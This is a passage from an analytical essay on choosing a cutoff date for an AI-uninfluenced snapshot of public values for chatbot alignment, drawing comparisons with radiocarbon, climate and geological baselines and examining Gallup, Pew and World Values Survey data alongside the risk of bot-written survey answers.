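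ChatGPT's release stands out in the same way. It has an exact date, it made the news, and most people who discuss AI remember roughly when it happened. Graham-Cumming's list of uncontaminated sources and the article by Burden and colleagues both use a 2022 cutoff. People also favor round dates, such as the end of 2021 for Speer's data and 1 January 2022 for Edwards's archive.

Agreeing on a cutoff lets research teams compare their snapshots without first working out whether a difference comes from the dates. A well-known date is also harder to manipulate, because a company that wants a different one has to explain why.

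A focal point can also stop a cutoff from creeping forward. Suppose a committee looks after a snapshot that ends on 30 November 2022, the date of ChatGPT's release, and a researcher asks it to accept an excellent survey that finished in January 2023. The extra two months seem harmless, so the committee agrees. Someone else then asks for March, and a third person for June. By the tenth request the committee is accepting evidence from 2025. Its members have also been using chatbots throughout, so their idea of how much influence is acceptable may have changed. If they refuse everything after ChatGPT's release, they have a reason that outsiders can understand, whereas a line on 14 February 2023 would be much harder to defend.

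None of this is evidence that AI influence on values began in November 2022. In Schelling's puzzle, any meeting place is correct as long as the other person goes there, but a cutoff can fail even if everybody agrees on it. If ranked feeds had already changed people's values by 2015, every snapshot based on an agreed 2022 cutoff would contain that influence.

Which date stands out also depends on who is choosing. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China when it launched, so researchers there might settle on the release of a Chinese chatbot instead. For an international snapshot, researchers in different countries would then need to agree explicitly on a date, even though a focal point is supposed to make such agreement unnecessary.

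### Radiocarbon dating and the year 1950

Scientists in other fields have also had to choose starting points where none was obvious. The most purely conventional of these is the one used in radiocarbon dating, which estimates the age of bone or wood from how much of its carbon-14, a slightly radioactive form of carbon, has decayed. Laboratories report ages in years "before present" and have agreed that "present" means 1950. An age of 1,000 years before present therefore means AD 950, whether someone reads it in 1980 or in 2026.

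If radiocarbon laboratories moved "present" from 1950 to 2000, every age would go up by 50 years, but the order of events and the gaps between them would stay the same. Moving a cutoff for values from 2022 to 2010, however, changes the content of the snapshot, because it removes 12 years of surveys.

Radiocarbon scientists also needed a standard for how much carbon-14 living things normally contain, which they couldn't set by convention alone. By 1950, smoke from coal and oil had diluted the carbon-14 in the air. Scientists therefore based the standard on wood that grew in 1890, before most of this dilution, and calculated that 99.3% of its carbon-14 would remain in 1950, given a half-life of about 5,730 years.

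Designers can copy the first half of that procedure by choosing evidence from before the disturbance. But values don't change according to a known law, as radioactive decay does, so designers can't copy the second half and calculate from a 1996 survey what the same public would have valued in 2022.

### The pre-industrial temperature

Climate scientists faced a similar problem in choosing a baseline. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep global warming "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels", but neither the agreement nor the treaty it builds on defines "pre-industrial".

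*Estimating Changes in Global Temperature since the Preindustrial Period* (Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues, 2017) describes how scientists had worked without a definition of "pre-industrial". The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, measured warming from the average of 1850 to 1900 as a practical choice. The final draft of one report called that period pre-industrial, but government delegates had the term removed. The same report measured the human effect on the atmosphere from 1750.

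The IPCC uses 1850–1900 to approximate pre-industrial temperatures, mostly because it is the earliest period with observations complete enough to estimate the temperature of the whole globe. But greenhouse gases had started to increase about a century before 1850, so people had probably already warmed the planet a little. Volcanic eruptions cooled the 1880s and 1890s, which may have partly hidden this warming.

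Hawkins and colleagues looked for a better baseline period, one close to the present, with little human influence and ordinary levels of solar and volcanic activity, and long enough to average out natural swings. They proposed 1720–1800, although few people were measuring temperatures then. They did not start with James Watt's 1769 patent for an improved steam engine, which is famous and has an exact date, because they judged that such inventions probably had little effect on the climate for several decades. ChatGPT's release has the same weakness as a date for the onset of AI influence, though the delay was shorter, because ChatGPT took time to reach much of the public.

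The two periods gave similar results. By 1986–2005, the world had warmed by 0.61°C since 1850–1900, and by a likely range of 0.55 to 0.80°C since 1720–1800. Hawkins told BBC News that he regarded the warming since 1850–1900 as a lower limit on the true amount.

Much of this approach also works for snapshots of public values. Designers can choose a period because good surveys exist for it, call it an approximation, and estimate how far it might be from values before AI influence. The IPCC also publishes the differences between several reference periods, so that readers who prefer another period can convert the figures. Snapshot designers could do the same.

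The comparison with climate baselines has two limits. Climate scientists could estimate temperatures before 1850 from the physics of greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic dust, but there is no comparable theory for estimating past values. A late baseline also gives a lower limit on AI's influence only if the earlier influence pushed in the same direction as the later one. If feeds made people value tradition more and chatbots made them value it less, a 2022 baseline could exaggerate AI's net effect.

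In its abstract, *Estimating changes in global temperature* by Hawkins et al. also suggests stating temperature limits relative to a modern baseline instead of one from the distant past, because the modern baseline would be less uncertain. Designers could likewise measure further changes in public values from today, but they would still need an older snapshot as a standard free of AI influence.

### The epoch that geologists rejected

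Geologists considered and rejected a working group's proposal that human changes to the whole planet had started a new epoch, the Anthropocene, in 1952. The evidence was a thin layer of mud from the bottom of a Canadian lake, which contained fallout from nuclear tests, ash from burning fuel, pesticides and microplastics.

The proposal to make the Anthropocene a geological epoch needed a 60% majority in a specialist committee. According to the Institut Botànic de Barcelona's *The proposal for the ‘Anthropocene’ as a new geological epoch* (2024), 12 of its 18 members voted against, four voted in favour and two abstained. The main difficulty was whether one date could represent a change that began at different times in different regions.

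*The Anthropocene as an event, not an epoch* (2022) had already proposed that geologists could treat human impact as an ongoing event with different beginnings in different places, which would not need a precise start for the whole world. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) confirmed the committee's decision on 20 March 2024. The IUGS (2024) said it expected scientists, politicians and the public to keep using the word "Anthropocene", which it called an invaluable description of human impact.

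The working group challenged the vote, citing procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counter-arguments, according to a statement from the University of Vienna. Eos, an earth science magazine, reports that scientists thought plastics or other manufactured materials could have served as the marker just as well as fallout. Choosing among the traces of language models raises a similar problem, because the trace that is easiest to date may not be the one that matters.

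The geologists' solution suits anyone who only wants to describe what happened. A historian can write that AI influence on values spread unevenly from the late 1990s to the 2020s without choosing a single start date, particularly since text contamination began at different times in different languages. Geology also works without an official Anthropocene. But a designer has to decide which evidence to use, and one who declines to choose a cutoff and uses every available survey has in effect set the cutoff at today's date.

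### Printing, broadcasting and advertising

If designers should exclude values that AI has influenced, it may seem that they should also exclude values influenced by printing, radio, television and advertising. They could then use only values from before about 1450. No survey organisations existed then to record those values, and hardly anyone would want a chatbot to follow fifteenth-century moral views.

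It is hard to deny that other influences shaped public values before AI did. Carroll and colleagues list marketing, political campaigning, therapy, education and government "nudging" as fields that already make use of people's openness to influence. Surveys don't go back far enough to show public values before all of these influences. Modern opinion polling began in the 1930s, when many families already owned a radio, and the World Values Survey started in 1981, after decades of television.

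AI differs from earlier influences in that it adapts to each person, works at any hour and talks to millions of people at once, but most of these differences are matters of degree. Advertisers sent different letters to different households long before chatbots existed. If a cutoff depends on how much personalisation is too much, the same slippery-slope argument applies to it.

A better answer is the circularity described at the start, which affects older media only when their standards are based on the public's values. Suppose a country's only national broadcaster decides what counts as indecent by polling its viewers. After 30 years of programmes, the poll partly measures what the broadcaster has taught people to accept. An older poll would be a useful check on the broadcaster for the same reason that a snapshot is a useful check on a chatbot. In 2026, though, a designer aligning a chatbot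 can treat the broadcaster's influence as part of the public's ordinary history.

Climate scientists have made a similar decision. People may have changed the atmosphere several thousand years ago by clearing forests and burning vegetation. Hawkins and colleagues mention this but set it aside, assuming that such early influences don't matter for a baseline that policymakers will use. They decided how far back to look based on how the baseline would be used.

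### Counting only the makers of the system

Taken literally, the circularity argument justifies excluding only the influence of the system that designers are aligning. A model released in 2026 could not have influenced anyone in 2025, so a survey from 2025 would be acceptable.

This rule fails once a company releases a second model. Suppose each model moves some public value by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, and the company takes a new snapshot just before each release. After ten models, the value has moved by 0.2 standard deviations, but each comparison shows a change of only 0.02 because every new snapshot already includes the previous models' effects. To prevent this, the rule must also include the influence of the company's earlier systems.

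A rule based on the maker gives different companies different cutoffs.

| Maker | Early AI product for the public | Most cautious cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | 2020 |
| Meta | Learned ranking on Facebook | Between 2010 and 2013 |
| Google | A translation service that learned from data | 2006 |
| A firm founded in 2026 | Its first chatbot | 2026 |

One objection is that several chatbot makers also run the older technologies. Google has a translator, YouTube's recommendations, suggested replies and a chatbot. Meta has two of the largest feeds and an AI assistant. X and the chatbot Grok have had the same owner since Grok appeared in 2023. These companies can't easily call feeds an outside influence, because they built them. The rule would set Google's cutoff 14 years earlier than OpenAI's, even though both would be trying to learn the values of the same public.

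The new firm could use a 2025 survey whose respondents may have absorbed views from its competitors' chatbots. If it also trained its model on those chatbots' answers, the model would probably share some of their tendencies, and the survey would make those tendencies look like public values.

Ownership is also a poor guide to what should count. Microsoft, which now makes the chatbot Copilot, helped launch the American news channel MSNBC in 1996. If everything a chatbot maker has ever done counts, then cable television counts, and so does advertising, which earns Google and Meta most of their money. Companies also buy and sell products, and it would be odd if a feed's past influence started to count on the day a chatbot company bought it.

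A more workable rule would count the influence of all systems of the same kind as the one being aligned, whoever made them, and of any other AI systems from its maker that connect to it. For a company that only makes chatbots, the cutoff would be 2022, or 2020 for the very cautious. For X it would be earlier, because people can question Grok about posts without leaving the feed, and Grok and the feed may influence them together. The rule still requires judgement about which connections matter. But it stops the cutoff from moving back anywhere near 1450, and it keeps a company from benefiting if its older products changed the standard for its newer ones.

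### Replacing the date with something less sharp

Designers could avoid some of these arguments by replacing the single date with a range, which is the simplest alternative. The IPCC's baseline is an average over half a century, which reduces the effect of any unusual year. Designers could accept evidence from before 2010, reject evidence from after November 2022, and mark everything in between as doubtful. If a conclusion about public values holds with and without the doubtful evidence, it doesn't matter where in the range AI influence began. If the conclusion changes, designers know there is a problem, but someone still has to decide what to do.

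The cutoff date could also vary, with different dates for text in different languages and later dates for surveys of groups that took up chatbots late. This would follow the facts more closely. However, a snapshot that combined one group's views from 2010 with another's from 2022 would describe a public that never existed at any one time. Speakers of a small language might also reasonably object that it was unfair for a chatbot to hold them to their views from 2010 while treating their neighbours' views from 2022 as current. And a community without chatbots could still pick up chatbots' ideas from other people, like the grandfather in Nestor's country.

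Designers could also use all the evidence and give it less weight as exposure to AI increases. A simple rule would multiply each person's answers by

weight = 1 − exposure

where exposure is 0 for someone who has had no contact with the system and 1 for someone who uses it every day. This treats contamination as a matter of degree, and avoids throwing away a survey because it finished a week too late.

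Weighting has a drawback because exposure isn't spread evenly. In the Pew survey of February 2026, 57% of American adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Suppose half of all adults are under 50, and designers give users a weight of zero and everyone else a weight of one. The older half then supplies 72 ÷ (72 + 43), or about 63%, of the answers that count. Designers can correct for age, because surveys record it, but they can't fully correct for traits such as distrust of technology, which may make people avoid chatbots and also affect what they value. Someone would also have to defend the exact weights, as with degrees of truth. Asking a chatbot once about a divorce may influence a person's values more than using one every day to fix spreadsheets.

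### What people would have valued without the system

All these alternatives still rely on what people valued at some time in the past. The counterfactual baseline instead uses the values people would hold now if the system had not influenced them, so it allows for changes that would have happened anyway.

Carroll and colleagues give a precise definition for one person. They imagine a system that always does nothing, and call the way the person's preferences would then develop their "natural reward evolution". Since nobody can predict this with certainty, it is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. A system influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

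P(history of preferences | the system acts) ≠ P(history of preferences | the system does nothing)

A system could score each of its actions by the preferences the person would probably have had at that moment without the system's influence. Suppose Bob rates conspiracy theories at −100 but would rate them at +100 if he became a believer, and there is a 30% chance that he would have become one by next year on his own. Showing him a conspiracy theory next year would score 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 100 = −40, so the system should not show him one. If the chance were 60%, the score would be +20. Neither score depends on whether the system's own videos have since converted him.

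The main difficulty is working out what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit this is hard in practice, and say designers should be especially careful where it is hardest.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and three co-authors, approximated a world without a recommender by estimating how people's preferences would change if a program recommended items at random. In the paper's main example, preferences stayed fairly mixed under random recommendations and drifted in the opposite direction from where the trained systems pushed them. The method can flag a system that moves people's preferences too far from this baseline, but it will also flag some harmless ones, because preferences can change safely in ways that random recommendations never produce.

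Random recommendations make some sense as a baseline for a feed, but there is no equivalent for a chatbot, because people wouldn't use one that answered at random. Without chatbots, a person with a moral problem might ask a friend, search the web or stop thinking about it, and each of these could lead to different values. For a whole public, designers would also have to guess how newspapers, schools and politics would have developed.

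Estimates of what people would have valued without AI become less certain the earlier they start. Suppose the public average on some value drifts unpredictably by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, with each year independent of the last. An estimate for 2026 that starts from 2022 has an expected error of around 0.04. Starting from 1997, the expected error is around 0.11, which could easily hide an AI effect of 0.05. Using a counterfactual baseline therefore still requires a choice between an early date and a recent one. It also means assuming that the changes people would have gone through without AI are a good enough standard, so a system that helps them think better gets no credit.

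Carroll and colleagues consider another approach, which avoids choosing between a person's past, present and possible future preferences. A system's behaviour counts as "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. They say their framework could be adapted to a group's changing preferences. Designers might therefore test a chatbot's behaviour against several snapshots of public values, say from 1996, 2009, 2019 and 2022, and allow only behaviour that meets this standard on all of them.

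Correcting a user's arithmetic would probably pass. Encouraging teenagers to question their parents' religion might pass on the 2022 snapshot but fail on the 1996 one, so the chatbot would have to avoid it. The more snapshots designers add, the less the system may do, and in Bob's example only inaction passes. Designers who find that too restrictive have to drop some snapshots, which means choosing dates again.

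## How much the choice of date changes the snapshot

Moving the cutoff from 2022 back to 2010 would change a snapshot of American opinion a lot. For example, support for same-sex marriage would go from a large majority to a minority. Moving it back two years, from ChatGPT's release to GPT-3's, would usually change much less, although it would change the most common answer on immigration.

### The same questions since 2010

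Gallup has asked Americans some questions in the same or nearly the same words for many years. The marriage figures below come from Gallup (2026), the immigration figures from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), and the abortion figures from Gallup's 2026 abortion results. *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (Cerda and Gramlich, 2026) reproduces Gallup's marijuana series. All figures are percentages of adults.

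| Answer | 2010 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 44 | 61 | 67 | 67 | 71 | 65 (2026) |
| Marijuana use should be legal | 46 | 60 | 66 | 68 | 68 | 64 (2025) |
| Immigration should decrease | 45 | 38 | 29 | 28 | 38 | 29 (2026) |
| Immigration is a good thing for the country | 57 | 72 | 75 | 77 | 70 | 73 (2026) |
| Abortion is morally acceptable | 38 | 43 | 43 | 44 | 52 | 49 (2026) |
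| Abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances | 54 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 (2026) |

Gallup's interviews were well timed for the 2020 and 2022 candidate dates. In 2020, Gallup finished asking about marriage, abortion and immigration by 4 June, a week before OpenAI began giving outsiders access to GPT-3. In 2022, it asked about them in May and July, some months before ChatGPT's release. The timing was worse in 2018, because Google announced Smart Compose on 8 May, while Gallup was asking about marriage and abortion from 1 to 10 May. A strict Smart Compose cutoff would have to use the 2017 survey, in which 64% supported same-sex marriage.

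Until 2020, Gallup asked whether marijuana use should be "made legal", and it has since dropped "made".

Most of these questions measure opinions about laws and policies, though the one about whether abortion is morally acceptable measures a moral judgement. Opinions tend to change faster than values, so a snapshot of values may depend less on the date than the table suggests.

### Which differences exceed sampling error

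Two surveys can give different results by chance, because each reaches only some of the public. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a proportion p give a certain answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If half of the 1,000 people surveyed give a particular answer, the margin of sampling error is about 3 points either way. Gallup gives a margin of 4 points for its 2026 surveys because it also allows for the weighting that makes its sample resemble the population. The difference between two such surveys includes the errors of both, so its margin is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

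Support for same-sex marriage was 27 points higher in 2022 than in 2010, nearly five times that margin. Between 2020 and 2022 it rose by only 4 points, which could be chance. A designer choosing between the release dates of GPT-3 and ChatGPT would therefore get snapshots with no clear difference on this question. Support for legal marijuana was 68% in both years.

The share of people who wanted less immigration rose by 10 percentage points between 2020 and 2022, to 38%, and became the most common answer. In 2020 the most common answer was to keep immigration at its present level (36%). A chatbot that treated the most common answer as the public's view would therefore favour a different policy depending on which model's release set the cutoff.

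The share calling abortion morally acceptable rose by 8 points over the same two years, just above the roughly 7 points needed for a statistically significant difference. The threshold is that high because Gallup now asks each moral question of only about 750 people, which gives a margin of error of 5 points.

The choice among dates from 2018 to 2022 therefore matters for immigration and the morality of abortion. For marriage and marijuana, it matters mainly whether the cutoff falls before the mid-2010s. The date matters least for the belief that abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances, which stays between 48% and 54% in every column. Views on abortion's legality still shifted somewhat, as the share who wanted it legal under any circumstances rose from 24% in 2010 to 35% in 2022.

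An older snapshot can match current opinion better than a newer one. The share of people who want less immigration reached 55% in 2024 and fell to 29% by June 2026, almost exactly its 2020 level. On this question, a 2020 snapshot is closer to current opinion than one from 2022 or 2024. An early cutoff still risks being outdated, but that risk doesn't grow steadily with the snapshot's age.

### Larger changes within parties

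National averages can understate how much the choice of date matters. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* reports that overall support for same-sex marriage barely moved between 2021 and 2025, while Democrats and Republicans moved apart. Republican support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). This 18-point drop is three times the national decline.

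Margins of error are wider for a party than for the whole country. If 300 of Gallup's 1,000 respondents were Republicans, a difference between two years would need to exceed about 8 points, or perhaps 10 after weighting, to stand out from sampling error. The fall in Republican support is still clearly larger than that. Republican support for legal marijuana followed a similar pattern, falling from 55% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, according to Cannabis Business Times. The date therefore matters more to a designer who wants a chatbot to represent each group's values and not just the national average.

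### No survey captures a single day

Gallup needs two or three weeks to interview 1,000 Americans, but a worldwide survey takes years. EUI, a university institute in Florence, lists the periods of the World Values Survey's waves (rounds). The eighth wave began in January 2024 and, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, should run until 2026.

| Wave | Interviews | Candidate dates inside the period |
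|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2005–2009 | None |
| 6 | 2010–2014 | Learned ranking on Facebook (between 2010 and 2013) |
| 7 | 2017–2022, plus India in 2023 | Smart Compose (2018), GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT (2022) |
| 8 | 2024–2026 (planned) | None, because every candidate is earlier |

Smart Reply (2015) and the ranked feeds of Twitter and Instagram (2016) arrived between waves 6 and 7. The oldest candidate, free online translation, dates from late 1997, during wave 3 (1995 to 1998).

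A wave's overall period is a poor guide to when any one country was surveyed. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* gives the interview dates for each of the 66 countries and territories in wave 7. Fifteen had finished interviewing by the launch of Smart Compose, 50 by the release of GPT-3, and 65 by the release of ChatGPT. The last was India, where interviews took place in June and July 2023.

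In an international snapshot, the cutoff determines which countries are included as well as when people answered. Moving it from ChatGPT back to GPT-3 removes all the wave 7 answers from Great Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Kenya, among others. It removes only some of Mongolia's, because interviews there ran from September 2019 to February 2021. Moving the cutoff further back to Smart Compose also removes China, Brazil and Japan. Because the mix of countries changes, the resulting "global" values could change a good deal even if nobody had changed their mind.

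For the United States alone, the choice among those three dates makes no difference to this survey, because the American interviews took place in April and May 2017, before all three.

Europe has some extra data points because the European Values Study, a sister survey to the World Values Survey, asked many of the same questions. It interviewed people in Britain between February and July 2018, and the World Values Survey did so between March and September 2022. The next British round is due in 2026, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* by the Policy Institute at King's. Researchers will then have British answers from before and after ChatGPT's release, but much else will have happened in the four years between them.

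### When the method matters more than the date

The British surveys of 2018 and 2022 also used different methods. Interviewers questioned everyone in person in 2018, while some people answered online or by post in 2022. Such a change can affect the results more than the choice of cutoff does.

*Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) describes three occasions when the Pew Research Center asked about the death penalty by telephone and online in almost the same weeks.

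| Date | In favour by telephone | In favour online |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 55% | 65% |
| January 2020 | 53% | 62% |
| August 2020 | 52% | 65% |

Telephone and online surveys of the same population in the same weeks differed by 9 to 13 points. Public opinion can't have differed that much, so the gap most likely arose because people answer differently when an interviewer is listening. Comparing Pew's August 2020 telephone result with its July 2026 online result of 66% gives a rise of 14 points, while comparing the online results from both dates gives a rise of one point.

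Gallup still polls by telephone. In Jones (2026), *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, support is 49%, the lowest since 1971 and 17 points below Pew's figure from three months earlier. Some of that gap may reflect a real change in opinion, since Angelus News' *Poll* reports that Gallup's interviews began the day after a failed execution in Tennessee. But the gap is larger than the difference between any two readings from 2016 on in the table of six questions. For a snapshot of views on the death penalty, the choice between telephone and online surveys may well matter more than the choice between 2018 and 2022.

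### What texts can add

Texts can help with timing, because people write every day. Researchers could use newspaper letters and forum posts to follow a debate in the years between two waves of the World Values Survey, or to compare the week before an event with the week after.

Researchers can't read the percentage of people who hold a view directly from what people write. If the number of posts defending abortion rights doubles in a month, the people who already held that view may be writing more. Researchers can partly address this by comparing a text-based measure with surveys in years that have both, and using it for years without surveys only if the two moved together. The comparison would have to use years before machine writing became common, and the relationship might not hold afterwards.

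### Changes that coincide with a candidate date

Several of Gallup's series change sharply near one of the candidate dates, but other explanations for these changes are at least as good as AI influence.

Support for legal marijuana jumped from 48% in 2012 to 58% in 2013, by which time Facebook was describing its ranking as machine learning. Gallup notes that the jump came after Colorado and Washington became the first states to legalise recreational use. Support fell to 51% in 2014, so part of the jump was probably chance or a brief reaction to the news.

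In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans calling abortion morally acceptable rose from 44% in 2020 to 52% in 2023. It had already reached 52% by May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, but a researcher with only the 2020 and 2023 surveys might attribute the rise to ChatGPT. Hogenboom-Jones reports in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* that attitudes shifted immediately after someone leaked a draft of the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion.

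Gallup's question about gay and lesbian relations comes closer to showing a break at ChatGPT's release. In May 2022, 71% of Americans called such relations morally acceptable, and a year later 64% did. But that figure stayed at 64% in 2024 and 2025, as the share of American adults using ChatGPT roughly doubled. If ChatGPT had caused the first drop, wider use would probably have caused another. Support for same-sex marriage also stayed at 71% from 2022 to 2023, which would be odd if ChatGPT had made Americans more conservative about homosexuality.

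Changes in opinion on immigration are even harder to attribute to chatbots. The share of respondents who wanted less immigration rose from 41% in 2023 to 55% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025. Chatbot use grew throughout, so it can't easily explain both the rise and the fall. Gallup mentions a dramatic drop in illegal immigration, which is a much better fit for the fall in 2025.

Even a clean break would show when people's answers changed, but not why. The pandemic and growing political polarisation could each explain changes between 2020 and 2022, and national averages can't separate their effects from those of AI. The lack of a break doesn't rule out AI influence either, because an effect that grew slowly with AI use would look like an ordinary trend.

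Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes a Dutch panel designed to compare the same people's answers in 2012, 2020 and 2026. If it also records chatbot use, it could partly meet the need for a long-running panel, though only the 2026 answers would come after ChatGPT's release.

### When a program answers the survey

Later surveys have a different problem, since a chatbot may have written some of the answers. Early evidence came from an experiment that Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West published in June 2023. They hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine writing, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is an obvious use for a chatbot, though, so the estimate is weak evidence about surveys in which people only tick boxes.

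Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied surveys more directly. About a third of their participants, recruited through the research website Prolific, said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Machine-written answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, particularly in descriptions of social groups. A researcher reading such answers could wrongly conclude that people had become more tolerant, when the change came from their use of language models.

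A program can also complete an entire survey. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that gave consistent answers in the character of an invented person. In results he published in November 2025, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless respondents and bots. This shows that someone could cheaply fill an online survey with invented people, but not how many surveys already contain them.

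The risk of chatbot-written answers depends on how researchers recruit and question people. It is highest when anyone can sign up online and earn money for each questionnaire. In most countries, interviewers for wave 7 of the World Values Survey questioned people in person, which makes it hard to use a chatbot. The British team plans to choose its 2026 respondents at random, so a fraudster could not simply enrol many invented people, but someone invited to answer online could still ask a chatbot for help.

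In Gallup's telephone interviews, support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2023 to 65% in 2026. If nobody had changed their mind, bots that always opposed it would have to supply about 8.5% of the answers to produce that fall, since 0.915 × 71 ≈ 65. That might be possible in a careless online survey, but it is very unlikely in telephone interviews, so bots probably didn't cause the fall. Unlike sampling error, the error from bot answers doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

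False answers are also a different problem from changed values. Suppose Tomas is paid to fill in questionnaires and lets a chatbot do it. He cares about tradition as much as he ever did, but the survey records that he doesn't. Ana answers every question herself and truthfully reports that tradition no longer matters to her, because a chatbot talked her out of it last year. Interviewing them both in person would correct Tomas's record, but Ana would give the same answer again.

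Someone who doubts that AI has changed anyone's values could still reject a 2025 survey of paid online volunteers but accept one conducted door to door in the same month.
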